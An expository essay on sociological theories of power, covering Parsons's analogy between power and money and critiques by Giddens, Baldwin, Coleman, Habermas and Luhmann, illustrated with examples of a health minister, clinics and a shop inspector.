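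Suppose the ministry closes forty village clinics, spends the savings on a large hospital in the capital, and announces that this serves the nation's health. If officials and most citizens accept the explanation, Parsons would regard the closures as a use of power on behalf of the collectivity. Giddens would ask how a hospital in the capital came to be a national goal. Perhaps the minister listened to the capital's doctors but not to the villagers. Parsons defined power by reference to collective goals and so took those goals as given. Giddens pointed out that the goals, and even the values behind them, may result from earlier conflicts between parties with unequal power.

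Giddens also thought that sociologists had been arguing about the wrong question. Parsons and Ralf Dahrendorf, a German sociologist who emphasized coercion, disagreed about whether shared values hold a society together. According to *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, the real issues are how such values form and how people maintain agreement on them. If a survey found that nine in ten villagers supported the new hospital, Giddens would want to know who had told them what about it, and what had happened to those who spoke against it.

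*Individuality and Society* presses the objection further. Parsons could treat power as a property of a social system only by assuming that the system existed and that everyone knew its boundaries. The American sociologist Robert Merton had warned that some groups in a society may regard a power as legitimate while others do not. In apartheid South Africa, for example, the white electorate could give its government general support and withdraw it at the next election, as in Parsons's second premise, but most of the people who had to obey that government had no vote. We can count only white voters as the collectivity and say that its leaders created power, or count everyone and say that they mostly used coercion, and the comparison with banks gives us no basis for choosing.

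### Whether distribution is a separate question

Parsons could have replied to Giddens with a point from his 1957 review. He acknowledged there that power has a distributive aspect, because people divide it among themselves, and a collective one, because they use it to reach common goals. Economists can study how much a country produces without asking who gets it. Likewise, Parsons could study how much a society can do together and leave Giddens to study who controls that power.

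This reply is enough to defeat the strict zero-sum thesis. Evidence that a minority holds most of the power in a country doesn't establish that the total is fixed, or that the minority is to blame for everyone else's weakness. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whom Read cites, calls the second inference the "blame fallacy", since a group can be powerless without anyone stopping it. For example, villagers may fail to save their clinic because nobody organized a meeting.

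However, the same reply can also be used to defend Mills. If the total amount of power and its distribution are separate questions, the total may rise while a small elite takes nearly all of the increase, or fall while the elite gains a larger share of what is left. So, as Read observes, even if Parsons was right about the concept of power, he had not disproved what Mills claimed about America.

It is harder to separate the total from its distribution for power than for wealth. An economist can add up the bread and ovens a country produces without knowing who decided what to produce. Parsons counted as power only what collective goals could justify, so we can't say whether the total has grown until we know whose goals count, and that depends on how power is distributed.

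Parsons described wealth as available to individuals, households and firms as well as to the whole society, but he never explained how more power for the system becomes more power for its members. Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but has nothing to report about the median household. Parsons did count voting as an exercise of power, but Read objects that citizens in this theory seem to use their power only to hand it to a government, which they must then obey.

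Read finds the most telling case in the work of the historical sociologist Michael Mann, who used Parsons's idea to explain how the first states arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. These states could do things in war and economic life that no earlier group could, which is a clear example of growth in collective power. Mann speculated that most of their inhabitants were nevertheless worse off, because the state had trapped them in relationships that they might otherwise have left. Accounts of that period have to be speculative, but this one shows that power can grow through cooperation without most of the cooperators gaining any.

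### What later theorists kept

Several later writers, including some of Parsons's critics, accepted that power need not be zero-sum. Giddens wrote in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that power is a means of getting things done, that it enables people as well as constraining them, and that it need not involve conflict. In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to their interests, which made any benefit to that person impossible by definition. In 2005 he replaced this with a definition that allowed for good effects, and called the harmful kind "domination".

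In a 1979 article on world politics, Baldwin noted that A's ability to get B to do something can increase at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it. His version of the argument doesn't rely on banks or collective goals. If two countries sign a treaty to share vaccine in an epidemic, each can obtain doses from the other that it couldn't have obtained before. They needn't share any other purpose, and they may remain rivals in everything else. This is probably the simplest refutation of the claim that power is inherently zero-sum.

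It helps less in explaining when power grows. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, who was sympathetic to Parsons, concluded in his book *Power* that there was no real dispute, because societies always contain both shared power and power at others' expense. Read finds this unhelpful because the two sides still disagree about how conflict and cooperation affect each other. He also thinks Giddens's later statement is too general. A slave-owner's power enables slaves to perform certain tasks while severely constraining them, so we need to know which arrangements leave people more able to choose and act.

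Mark Haugaard argued in a 2010 article on democracy that elections increase the total power of the political system, an answer Read considers among the most promising. The loser of an election accepts defeat because the same rules give it a chance of winning next time, whereas the loser of a fight without rules may stay subordinate for good. Both parties to an election therefore have a reason to preserve the rules, and the winner can govern without defending itself against the loser by force.

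This gives Parsons's second premise the support it needs, but also limits it. Voters can leave their support with a government between elections because they can take it elsewhere later. A minority that loses every election has no such option. Its members are like depositors who can't withdraw their money, so it would be odd to call the government's power over them credit. Whether a country meets Haugaard's condition depends on how power is distributed, so a theory of how total power grows must also cover distribution.

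We can keep Parsons's claim that a society's capacity to act together is not fixed, and that trust can enlarge it beyond what people could deliver if everyone called in their claims at once, but we can't assume, as he did, that the goals are shared in general. A larger total also doesn't imply that the members have more power. Read proposes that a better theory should trace gains and losses to individuals, households and classes. He doesn't require everybody to gain, because that would rule out any reform that takes power from those who have most of it. For the minister's vaccination law, we would have to ask what nurses, parents and clinic managers can each do that they couldn't do before, and what they can no longer refuse.

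## Objections to the comparison of power with money

Parsons's argument about political credit depends on his wider comparison of power with money. Money measures value and can be stored, transferred and used in many settings. It also circulates, because whoever receives it can spend it again. Critics have doubted that power has any of these properties in the same way.

### Relations and resources

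One objection, which comes before any about these properties, is that Parsons gave the name "power" to a resource. Baldwin pointed out that purchasing power is a relation in which A gets B to sell him something. Money is a resource that A can use for this purpose, but it doesn't guarantee success, and A can sometimes do almost as well by seeming honest or offering something to barter. Political scientists had learned to distinguish a resource, such as an army, from what a government gets others to do by using it. Parsons wrote that power symbolizes a capacity for effective collective action, which puzzles anyone who follows Dahl in thinking that power *is* such a capacity.

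Baldwin therefore compared political power with purchasing power and looked for the counterpart of money among the symbols of legitimate power, such as titles, uniforms, badges and votes. A man in a police uniform can stop traffic for a while even if he isn't a policeman, just as a forger can buy goods for a while with counterfeit money.

The American sociologist James Coleman, who later wrote *Political Money* (1970), had at first made a similar complaint about Parsons's concept of influence. He said that "influence" names an effect, while "money" names something people use to get effects. According to Baldwin, Coleman dropped the complaint after reading Parsons's paper several times, but did not explain why.

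Parsons could reasonably reserve the word "power" for the mechanism, since he thought Dahl's usage left him without a word for it. But he then had to distinguish the mechanism from its results. If a minister's power is what she uses to get clinics to vaccinate, their vaccinating can't also be her power.

### A unit of account

Baldwin imagined an economy with 500,000 goods and no money. Each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, for a total of about 125 billion exchange rates. If people agree to state all prices in rice, each good needs only one. Baldwin concluded that a general medium of exchange requires a common measure, because someone who accepts a thing only to trade it later has to estimate what it is worth to other people.

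Politics has no common measure like money. A minister may have a dozen inspectors, thirty loyal members of parliament and a friend at the treasury, but nobody can say how many inspectors one member of parliament is worth. Parsons acknowledged this "crucial difference" between money and power. Money varies along a single scale, while power also involves rank, which makes it harder to measure.

Baldwin argued that power is hard to measure because people have never agreed to value all political resources in terms of one of them, not because of its nature. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars. He suggested that prehistoric people may have found political power easier to measure than purchasing power, if they agreed that physical strength was what mattered in politics but had no comparable standard for trade.

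Parsons could answer that language also has no unit of value, yet people communicate in it well. That would support his claim that power is a medium, but not his claim that it closely resembles money. Baldwin is right about this property, because a polity without a common measure is like an economy that does not yet have money.

### Keeping power for later

Deutsch thought that people could save and invest power as well as spend it. A minister, for example, needn't issue all her orders in her first week. The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas, who adopted part of Parsons's theory of media, was more doubtful. Skerlep explains in *Krmilni mediji in posplošene forme komuniciranja* that Habermas regarded an elected representative's mandate as a kind of deposit of power that tends to decay, because the use of power often creates a counter-power. After a year of vaccination orders,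 for instance, the clinic managers may have formed an association and hired a lawyer to resist the minister.

The minister can't save up power by leaving it unused, as she could with money. If she issues no orders for three years, she can't issue four years' worth in the fourth, because the clinics have only so many hours in a week. Her mandate also ends on the same day however little she has used it.

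Savings also lose value through inflation, as Parsons could point out, but a saver can still add this year's money to last year's. The minister can't accumulate unused authority over the clinics in this way, though she can hold power in reserve, which is all that Parsons's freedom of timing requires.

### Handing power to someone else

A ten-pound note works equally well for any owner, whereas power tends to stay attached to the person who holds it. Skerlep reports that Habermas thought this tendency was strong, and that power could serve as a medium only where people had largely overcome it. For example, a manager who agreed to open his clinic on Sundays because he had known the minister for twenty years may be less willing to do so for her successor.

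Coleman considered the separation of power from particular people and their bloodlines a major achievement of modern society. His example of the personal power that remains is the threat to resign. If a minister says she will leave unless the cabinet funds her programme, she is relying on her colleagues' wish to keep her in particular, since someone else could fill the post. She could probably make the threat only a few times.

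This history supports Parsons, because it means that a successor can take over most of the power of an office. But the holder seldom decides who gets it. The minister can delegate the vaccination programme to her deputy, overrule him and take it back, though she can't sell it or leave it to a relative. A baker needs nobody's permission to give away ten pounds, whereas people usually transfer power under rules that someone else has made.

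### What the recipient of an order receives

One objection is that power can't be passed on as freely as money. A baker who sells a loaf for £2 can spend the £2 on anything. A clinic manager who receives an order to vaccinate on Tuesdays gains the power to order his nurses to come in on Tuesdays, but he can pass that power only down the hierarchy and only for the same purpose. The nurses at the end of the chain have a duty to come in but gain no power to pass on.

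Parsons would have us look at the whole circuit, in which voters authorize the government that eventually sends them orders. Baldwin saw some merit in this. In a western, for example, a townsman pins a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, who can then use it to exercise legitimate power. A speeding driver who tells a policeman that taxpayers pay his wages partly understands this exchange.

In this circuit, people gain no power by obeying orders. A baker who sells twice as many loaves takes in twice as much money, but a manager has one vote however many orders he carries out, including none.

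Obligations can circulate as money under some conditions, as in a case Coleman described. In industrial Lancashire around 1800, manufacturers paid each other with bills of exchange, which were debts due some months later. A creditor would endorse a bill to pay his own creditor, and everyone who endorsed it guaranteed it. Local businessmen accepted these bills more freely than Bank of England notes. The minister can't pay with the binding obligations that people owe her. For example, the builder of her new office won't accept a clinic manager's duty to vaccinate children as payment.

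Baldwin also thought that Parsons and Deutsch had misdescribed barter. They contrasted it with the exchange of general support for general leadership, as if trading in general terms made an exchange monetary. Barter is usually defined as direct exchange, however general its terms. Trading a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is a large barter deal, and voters who give a government their loyalty are giving it support itself rather than a token of support. Power does move around a polity through a series of authorizations, but the claim that it circulates as money does is the weakest part of the analogy.

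### Use in different areas of life

Money buys more kinds of things, from more people, more quickly than any other resource. Economists can therefore usually ignore what it can't buy, but political scientists have to consider the scope of a person's power, because even a chief executive's powers are narrow in a constitutional democracy. For example, a minister can close a clinic but can't make a newspaper drop a story.

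Parsons argued that a complex polity needs a generalized medium because it could not run on barter. Baldwin objected that complex polities exist even though their symbols of power work only within narrow limits. He also suspected that these limits protect people. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party may give someone power in homes, in shops and on the street, so he wondered whether anyone should want a political equivalent of money.

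Parsons's definition can be defended against this objection because a capacity can be general in his sense without being unlimited. Power is a general medium within an office's area of authority, and people have good reasons to confine it to that area.

### What Baldwin rejected and what he kept

Baldwin objected to the comparison between force and gold. Parsons at times wrote as if the value of money rested partly on gold, which most economists considered wrong. Gold had played several roles in monetary history, and when Baldwin wrote, it was illegal for Americans to pay a debt with it. Baldwin feared that the comparison would lead readers to treat force as the base of all other power, when power can rest on many bases. Parsons's observation that governments fall back on force when people stop trusting them may well be true, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with gold.

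He was much more favourable to the comparison with banking, but stressed that credit keeps growing only if the borrowed money returns to the banks. In politics, this means that people who receive support must trust the system enough to return it. When the minister gives the nurses' association a say in her programme, political credit will grow if the association then backs the ministry, but not if it uses its new position to set up a rival service.

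Baldwin also kept the idea of political inflation, but distinguished it from a mere increase in the symbols of power. If everyone wore a police uniform, real policemen would find it harder to get anyone to obey them, but if the police force grew in line with the population, people might obey them as readily as before. He also suggested looking for a political counterpart of employment, and hypothesized that constitutional government requires people to leave many political resources unused.

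Baldwin thought political exchange resembled barter, so he advised political scientists to read about non-market economies and the early economists rather than advanced econometrics. Mitchell, an admirer of Parsons, had called the new concept of power revolutionary, but Baldwin expected a smaller change, at most "a reshuffling of the cabinet".

### Which differences new institutions could remove

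Some of these failures might be due to undeveloped political institutions rather than to the analogy. Coleman noted that modern democracies still use forms of government copied from Greece and Rome, while economies have gone from barter to bank credit. He asked which differences between power and money are intrinsic to political and economic transactions, and which are accidents that new institutions could remove.

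Power's attachment to particular people was partly contingent, since bureaucracy has removed much of it. Its narrow range is also contingent, in that governments could widen it, although Baldwin gave reasons for not wanting them to. It is harder to tell whether power's lack of a common unit is contingent. Baldwin thought that people only needed to agree on one, but it is difficult to imagine what would lead them to value a judge's ruling in votes.

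What people use power for is a better candidate for an intrinsic difference between power and money. Coleman described the actions that political power controls as roughly like public goods, which many people share. Unlike a loaf of bread, which goes to its buyer, a vaccination law applies to the whole country, including those who voted against it. Improving the medium would not allow each voter to have a different law.

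New institutions could still make political support easier to divide. In 1908, the political scientist Arthur Bentley pictured society as a set of activities backed by interest groups. Churchgoing and saloon-keeping, for example, clash over whether saloons may open on Sundays. Coleman remarked that Bentley never considered letting citizens give their votes to the activities themselves, which would then have representatives in the legislature. A parent could then support child health without also having to support a party's tax policy.

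### Power before recognition

Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, rejected the idea that power is a symbol. He regarded it as a concrete capacity that rests on control of force and exists before anyone acknowledges it as lawful. He also argued that power establishes a relation of its own, between a superior and a subordinate, whereas money is an instrument people use within their relations.

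In a coup, soldiers might seize the ministries and the radio station, and civil servants might stay at home because a general has told them to. Parsons would call this coercion until people accept the general's right to give orders. If they come to accept it over the next two years, he would have to say that power appeared during that time, even though the civil servants may have obeyed throughout.

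Parsons has a better answer if we ask why the soldiers obey. The general couldn't coerce an army alone. He could act that night because his officers already accepted his orders as binding, so some recognition came before the capacity to seize the ministries. Chazel is right about the civil servants, who faced a capacity they had never recognized, but an organized force already contains something like Parsons's medium.

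His point about hierarchy is harder to answer. A buyer and a seller can part as equals and never meet again, whereas the clinic manager is still the minister's subordinate after he has carried out her order. Parsons could reply that the ranks belong to authority, which he treats as the code of power. But a medium whose code places one party below the other needs a justification that money may not need. Habermas built his own account on this difference.

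### Acting together without discussion

Habermas began by asking how people coordinate their actions. One way is to talk. When a doctor tells a mother that a vaccine is safe, the doctor implies that this is true, that it is appropriate for her to give the advice, and that she means it. The mother can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Habermas called action coordinated in this way communicative action.

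Money and power let people coordinate without discussion. As Skerlep explains Habermas's view, a buyer and a seller need to agree only about the consequences of the exchange, and each works out whether the deal is worth it. A clinic manager can likewise read the minister's order, consider what will happen if he refuses, and act. Neither he nor the minister has to convince the other, which saves a great deal of time in a country with thousands of clinics.

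Habermas distinguished the systems of the economy and the state administration from the lifeworld, the shared background of language, customs and relationships within which people reach understandings. He believed a task could move from the lifeworld to a system only if it concerned material reproduction, meaning the production and distribution of what people need to live. He therefore accepted only money and power from Parsons's list of media for society.

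Habermas accepted power as a money-like medium despite seeing its defects. Skerlep records Habermas's remarks that seals and uniforms can't be measured as prices can, and that power is often informal. Künzler (1989), in *Medien und Gesellschaft*, argues that Habermas had to keep power as a medium because of how he had built his theory. If money were the only medium, he would have had no comparable account of how a modern administration works.

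### Why power needs more justification than money

According to Skerlep, Habermas concluded that the problem of legitimation arises for power but not for money as a medium. A customer who finds a loaf too expensive can try another shop. If he thinks private property is unjust, that is a question about the political order, which the baker doesn't have to answer.

He explained the difference by comparing a typical exchange with a typical order. An exchange is in principle good for both parties, so each need only consider his own interests. The clinic manager may lose by obeying, since he gives up a free Tuesday and some of his discretion. To see the order as more than a threat, he has to believe that it serves a goal he shares. The minister has a large say in what counts as such a goal, so the manager also needs to be able to ask for reasons and dispute them.

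Parsons knew that power needed legitimation, but in Skerlep's account of Habermas's criticism, he assumed that the polity received it automatically from society's values. Luhmann thought enacted law was enough to legitimate power. Habermas thought that neither values nor law could establish legitimacy permanently, because people can always ask whether a law is right or whether a traditional value deserves their support.

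The contrast between power and money depends partly on how questions of legitimacy are classified. When a government prints too much money, people soon question its right to do so, but Habermas would count this as a question about the government rather than about money. Still, a shopper can accept a banknote without any opinion of the people who issued it. By contrast, a manager who thinks a minister has no right to command him may go on obeying, but out of fear, and the minister will need more inspectors to enforce her orders.

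Power thus lets officials act without discussion, but only as long as discussion can justify their right to do so. Habermas later made this dependence more explicit by claiming that all political power derives from the "communicative power" of citizens. Flynn finds his use of this concept unclear enough to allow two readings, but both are far from the idea of power as a medium that works like cash.

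### Why influence and value commitments are different

Habermas pointed out that influence, unlike money, has to be backed by reasons when someone questions it. If a parent asks a paediatrician how she knows that a vaccine is safe, she can't offer more influence in the way a buyer can raise his offer from £2 to £3. She has to say which trials she relies on, or why the parent should trust the people who ran them.

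Value commitments raise the same difficulty. If the minister reminds a nurse that she believes in protecting children, the nurse can dispute what that value requires. She can reply that exhausted nurses make mistakes and that protecting children means going home at six.

Habermas therefore called influence and value commitments generalized forms of communication. They shorten discussions, because people often accept a trusted person's word, but they don't replace the reasons people could give in a discussion. According to Skerlep's summary, Habermas thought that Parsons's analogies became vaguer the further they moved from money, until they were only metaphors.

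Parsons could respond that most parents never ask about the trials and couldn't judge them if they did. In everyday use, a famous doctor's reputation may work much like a coin. But the cases differ in how the parties deal with a challenge. Parents who learn that the doctor has no evidence have a reason to stop believing her, whereas a baker who learns that his customer has no good reason for wanting a loaf can still take the £2.

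### When media do damage

In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, a chapter of his *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas argues that replacing discussion with money or power is harmful only when these media take over tasks that people can't remove from the lifeworld. He names three: passing on a culture, holding groups together and bringing up children. He calls the result the colonization of the lifeworld, and discusses the spread of legal regulation in West Germany as an example.

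The vaccination programme includes tasks of both kinds. The ministry can buy vaccine and order clinics to store it at the right temperature, and this works whatever the drivers think about immunology. But suppose the ministry fines doubtful parents £200 instead of sending doctors to talk to them. More children may get vaccinated that year, but a mother who pays attention only to the fine learns nothing about the disease, and she may now distrust the doctor who reported her. The ministry can make her comply by fining her, but it can't make her understand that way, and it may need her understanding for the next vaccine.

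Habermas also proposed a mechanism for colonization. Money and power depend on the lifeworld because people have to anchor both media in law before economies and administrations can use them. When an economy or a government is in trouble, it can prevent open breakdown by damaging people's culture and personal lives, which leaves them alienated and less sure of what they belong to. In capitalist societies, money and bureaucracy reshape what people do as employees, consumers, citizens and clients of the state. Under bureaucratic socialism, he expected the damage to come through politically important memberships rather than private households.

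He wanted researchers to test where the boundary lies instead of deducing it from a theory. This demand is sensible but hard to meet, since alienation has many possible causes. Jütten (2011) argues that the colonization thesis is still compelling and should be central to critical theory. Other philosophers have worried that Habermas conceded too much to systems theory, and the example of a hospital suggests why. Its staff follow orders, but they also argue throughout the day about whether the orders make sense, and patients would be worse off if they stopped arguing.

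A more modest version of the thesis avoids this problem by distinguishing tasks, wherever people perform them, according to whether they still get done when people merely comply. For example, people who merely comply will usually store vaccine at the right temperature, but they won't teach a child to care about other people.

### A medium without the monetary analogy

If power has no unit, can't accumulate and earns nothing for those who obey, it is unclear why it should still be called a medium. Künzler is suspicious of the whole category. Parsons, Luhmann and Habermas have between them classed love, truth, health, art and many other things as media, but all three agree only on money and power. Künzler argues that each of them needed media for his theory of society, worked out what they had to be like, and then looked for examples, rather than deriving the concept from features the examples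 shared.

Künzler also found two incompatible models in Parsons. Parsons used language to explain how people interact and money to explain how subsystems exchange products. In Künzler's view, Parsons tacitly chose the monetary model by reinterpreting language itself in monetary terms. Most of the objections in Baldwin's article apply to the monetary model.

All three theorists share a more limited idea, that through a medium a person learns what someone else has chosen or intends and is also motivated to go along with it. A manager who has never met the minister learns from her order that his clinic will vaccinate on Tuesdays, and because the order is official, he has a reason to arrange his week accordingly. This idea doesn't require a common measure of power, and the manager needn't receive anything he can spend. It leaves open why he accepts a stranger's choice in the first place, which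 is the question Luhmann began with.

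## Luhmann's account of power as a code of communication

A minister may not want to buy vaccine until she knows that clinics will set aside time to give it, while clinic managers may not want to set aside time until they know that she has bought it. Each side's best choice depends on a choice that the other has not yet made. Luhmann called this problem double contingency and gave it a chapter in *Social Systems* (1995). Something is contingent if it could be otherwise, and the contingency is double because both sides can say yes or no, and both know it. Mile (2021), in *How to Conceptualise Power?*, explains that Luhmann regarded truth, money, love and power as different solutions to this problem, which emerged in the course of history.

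Anyone who understands a proposal can also refuse it, and writing makes refusal easier. A manager who would find it awkward to turn the minister down in person can leave her letter unanswered. Guzzini (2001), in *Another sociology for IR?*, reports that Luhmann saw media as a response to this growing distance between receiving information, understanding it and accepting it. Language lets the manager understand the minister's proposal, and a medium adds a reason to accept it.

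Refusal also becomes more likely as a society grows more complex. In a village where everyone keeps the same animals and fears the same diseases, what suits the headman will often suit his neighbours. But the minister knows little about a clinic manager's budget, staff contracts and waiting list, so her plans will suit him only by luck. In Luhmann's account, power developed because people could rely less and less on their interests happening to coincide.

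### Reduction of complexity

A situation is complex when it contains more possibilities than anyone can realize. Ten clinics that can each vaccinate on any one of five weekdays can arrange their week in 9,765,625 ways (5¹⁰). The minister can reduce these to one by choosing Tuesday for all of them, but only if the managers use her choice as a premise for their own decisions. They then treat Tuesday as settled and decide which nurses to call in and which rooms to clear.

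The minister may have chosen Tuesday because of school timetables, delivery routes and the price of diesel. The managers can plan their week around that choice without weighing these factors again or even knowing about them. Zakošek, in *Moć kao komunikacijski medij*, a Croatian introduction to Luhmann's theory, emphasizes that the rejected possibilities stay in the background. Here, a manager can still ask for Thursday, and next year's minister can reopen the decision.

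Power differs from other media in how it lets people build on each other's choices. When a manager accepts an epidemiologist's finding that measles is spreading, he adopts something she has learned about the world, but he still decides what to do about it. With power, one person's action becomes the premise of another person's action.

In *Macht*, Luhmann described this as the transmission of reduced complexity from one party to another. He later gave up the word "transmission" because it implies that the sender loses what is sent, and the minister still has her decision after announcing it. This change also removed a difficulty that had troubled Parsons's critics, who could not find anything that passes from the minister to the manager like a coin.

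### Influence before power

People accept each other's choices for many reasons other than threats. Luhmann described three ways influence can spread beyond a single occasion. A manager may follow the minister's advice because he has always done so, which Luhmann called authority. (Parsons had used this word for the rules about who may decide.) He may also follow it because her advice on other subjects turned out well, which is reputation, or because the other managers follow it, which is leadership.

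A history of compliance or a good reputation can greatly reduce the need for argument. If every clinic has followed the ministry's advice for ten years, a manager who wants to depart from it will have to explain why, while those who follow it need give no reasons. Reputation works similarly, because people assume that the minister could justify her advice if asked.

But a new manager has no history with the ministry, a minister with a good record on vaccines may have none on hospital building, and if a dozen managers refuse her, others start to imitate them. Zakošek explains that these forms of influence depend on one another and remain tied to particular topics and settings. Luhmann thought a complex society also needed a medium that could motivate people when habit, past success and the example of others were not enough.

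### A choice between two packages

Power relies on an outcome that both parties want to avoid, the power-subject more than the power-holder. Luhmann called it an avoidance alternative.

Suppose a ministry inspector finds a chemist's shop keeping its vaccine in an unreliable fridge. He tells the shopkeeper he will close the shop unless she replaces the fridge. In some arbitrary unit, replacing the fridge would be a burden of 20 for her, and closure a burden of 100. Closure would also be a burden of 10 for the inspector, who would face paperwork, hearings and complaints from her customers.

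Before the inspector spoke, she could stay open with either fridge, and she preferred to keep the old one. The code of power sorts the possibilities into two combinations, a new fridge with an open shop or the old fridge with a closed one. It marks the first as preferred and the second as the outcome to avoid. She can no longer keep the old fridge and stay open. Other things she might have discussed with the inspector, such as the fridge's age or his manners, are replaced by one yes-or-no question.

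Both parties have to understand this code. If the inspector closed shops with bad fridges without saying why, no shopkeeper would have a reason to buy a new fridge. The entry *Power (Macht)* in *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, therefore describes power as generating a motive rather than relying on one that people already have. This is perhaps a little too strong, because the shopkeeper already wanted to keep her shop, and the order made that depend on buying a new fridge.

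### When the inspector's power fails

The shopkeeper compares 20 with 100 and buys the fridge. Strictly, she also has to consider how likely the inspector is to close the shop. Let *p* be the chance that he closes it if she refuses, and *q* the chance that he closes it even if she complies. On average, refusing costs her 100*p* and complying costs her 20 + 100*q*. She does better to comply if

100*p* > 20 + 100*q*, or *p* − *q* > 0.2.

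The new fridge must therefore make closure more than 20 percentage points less likely. If the inspector always does what he has said, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and she has an easy decision. Changing the figures shows several ways in which his power can fail:

| Situation | Cost of complying to her | Cost of closure to her | Cost of closure to him | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original order | 20 | 100 | 10 | Complies |
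| He orders her to rebuild the whole storeroom | 120 | 100 | 10 | Refuses, because closure is cheaper |
| She is about to retire | 20 | 15 | 10 | Refuses, because closure is cheaper |
| Hers is the only chemist's shop in town | 20 | 100 | 90 | Refuses if she thinks the chance that he will act is below one in five |
| He closes shops at random | 20 | 100 | 10 | Refuses, because complying does not protect her |

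When the order is too expensive or the shopkeeper is about to retire, she would rather accept the avoidance alternative than comply. The inspector must then either close the shop or give up. Mile points out that she is showing some power of her own, since she has forced him into a choice he wanted to avoid.

When the shop is the only one in town, the threat is as frightening as before but harder to believe. Once she has refused, the inspector has to compare the 90 he would lose by closing the shop with whatever he would lose by backing down. If he would lose only 40 by backing down, he will probably find a reason to let her keep the fridge, and she may guess this in advance.

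If an official closes shops at random, an owner can't protect her shop by obeying him. Suppose he closes half of all shops whatever their owners do. She can then expect to lose 50 if she refuses to replace her fridge and 70 if she replaces it. Random punishment can therefore make everyone afraid of the official without giving them a reason to do what he asks.

A threat also cannot make someone do the impossible. Luhmann observed in *Macht im System*, a manuscript from the late 1960s, that all power depends on the possibility of the action it demands. If nobody makes a fridge that meets the inspector's standard, he cannot get one even by raising the penalty for refusal to a million.

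Luhmann's condition is that the power-subject should want to avoid the sanction more than the power-holder does. In the example, the shopkeeper compares closure with buying a fridge, and the inspector compares closure with backing down. Neither compares 100 with 10, and there may be no common scale on which anybody could. Guzzini summarises the condition as the power-subject wanting to avoid the outcome "relatively more", which makes best sense if each party's dislike of the outcome is relative to that party's other options.

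The condition does help to explain who can threaten whom. Suppose the minister has publicly promised every town a chemist's shop, so the inspector would lose 100 if the shop closed, while the shopkeeper would lose only 10 because she has another job waiting. She can now tell him to drop the order about the fridge or she will shut the shop herself. Both still want to avoid a closure, but she has become the power-holder. Guzzini compares Luhmann's idea with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's account of power in world politics. In that account, when two states depend on each other, the less dependent one has power over the other.

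### Whose decision it was

The shopkeeper might buy a new fridge because the inspector has ordered her to, but also because the old one is noisy, a supplier is holding a sale, and her sister has been telling her for months to replace it. Under Dahl's definition, an investigator would ask whether she would have bought it without the order. Luhmann objected that every effect has an unlimited number of causes, so anyone who names one has made a selection. Power involves one such selection, in which people attribute the purchase to the inspector's decision.

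His position on this point hardened over time. Guzzini notes that *Macht* still accepted Dahl's comparison of power with causation, though in a more abstract form. By 1981 Luhmann argued that power is present only when participants themselves understand their behaviour in terms of it. His posthumous book on politics, *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* (Luhmann 2000), treats even the power-holder's intention as something that observers construct. Nobody can look into the inspector's mind, but people must attribute an intention to him to hold him responsible.

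These attributions affect whether other people comply. If the whole street believes that the inspector made the shopkeeper replace her fridge, the next shopkeeper will expect him to prevail and be more likely to comply. Luhmann concluded that power rests on anticipation. The inspector gives orders because he expects people to obey, and they obey because they expect him to act if they don't. The participants may disagree about where this circle begins. The minister may credit her own firmness while her staff credit their own patience, but the ministry can function either way as long as the staff keep following orders.

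Some people subject to power never consider refusing. A shopkeeper may replace her fridge every ten years because regulations require it, without ever wanting to do anything else. Guzzini reports that Luhmann counted such cases as power too, even though the power-holder overcomes no opposing will.

Dahl worried about a company president whose policies all came from the head of the sales department. In Luhmann's terms, the president does have power over the other officials, because they treat the policies as his decisions and plan accordingly. The sales head's influence on the president would count as power only if both of them understood it that way. Luhmann's approach is therefore good at explaining why official decisions have effects, but less good at identifying someone who shapes those decisions without holding the office.

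### Why carrying out the threat counts as failure

If the shopkeeper refuses and the inspector closes her shop, then on Luhmann's account his power has failed, though many people would say he has shown his power over her. The inspector wanted a reliable fridge, and he now has a locked shop, costs of 10 and one fewer place where people can get the vaccine.

*Power (Macht)* gives an example from international politics. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations gave it a deadline to withdraw. The UN would have had power over Iraq if Iraq had obeyed, but the deadline passed, and a coalition of states drove the Iraqi army out. The outcome was much the same as if Iraq had obeyed, but it took military force, which the ultimatum had been meant to make unnecessary.

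Someone who imposes a sanction on one person may still gain power over others. When the inspector closes one shop, his threat has failed with that shopkeeper, but the owners of twenty more may take the closure as a warning and hurry to replace their fridges. *Power (Macht)* applies the same reasoning to physical force, whose effect on power depends on what people accept afterwards rather than on what it did to anyone's body.

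The inspector could also have left the shopkeeper no choice by sending men to replace her fridge. But he would have had to choose the model, find space for it and get somebody to check the temperature every day. According to Mile, Luhmann thought that the more someone uses compulsion, the more of the deciding they have to do themselves. When the shopkeeper complies with an order, she makes all these small choices for the inspector.

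Zakošek concludes that power grows with the number and variety of choices open to both parties. A guard who drags a prisoner along a corridor controls his movements completely but gets nothing else from him. An inspector has more power if a shopkeeper follows his order when she could have appealed, moved her business or stopped selling vaccine. He also has more power if he could have ordered many other things, because she must then consider what he may want next.

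### Violence in the background

Luhmann nevertheless thought that power depends on physical force. He argued that every medium must deal with the bodies of the people who communicate, and he called the arrangement for doing so a symbiotic mechanism. Truth relies on perception, money on the satisfaction of needs, and love on sexuality. Power relies on force because the threat of it can back almost any demand and is fairly reliable.

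The threat works as power only while it is not carried out, because communication is supposed to influence the shopkeeper without the inspector having to act in her place. Once the police are carrying her out of the shop, their action has replaced the communication, and she no longer has a choice to influence. Guzzini compares this opposition between power and violence with the view of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who separated the two because she thought that power, unlike violence, required consent. Luhmann reached a similar separation without referring to consent or legitimacy.

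According to Morgner and King's introduction to Luhmann's *Trust and Power*, a state can keep violence in the background by shifting it into the past and the future. People picture force as something that was present at the start of the political order, perhaps in a war or a revolution, and that gave rise to rules which no longer depend on it. They also picture it as a future event that will not happen to them if they keep those rules. A shopkeeper can therefore deal with an inspector without either of them thinking about truncheons. This arrangement makes what Luhmann calls the "omnipresence of physical force" unnecessary.

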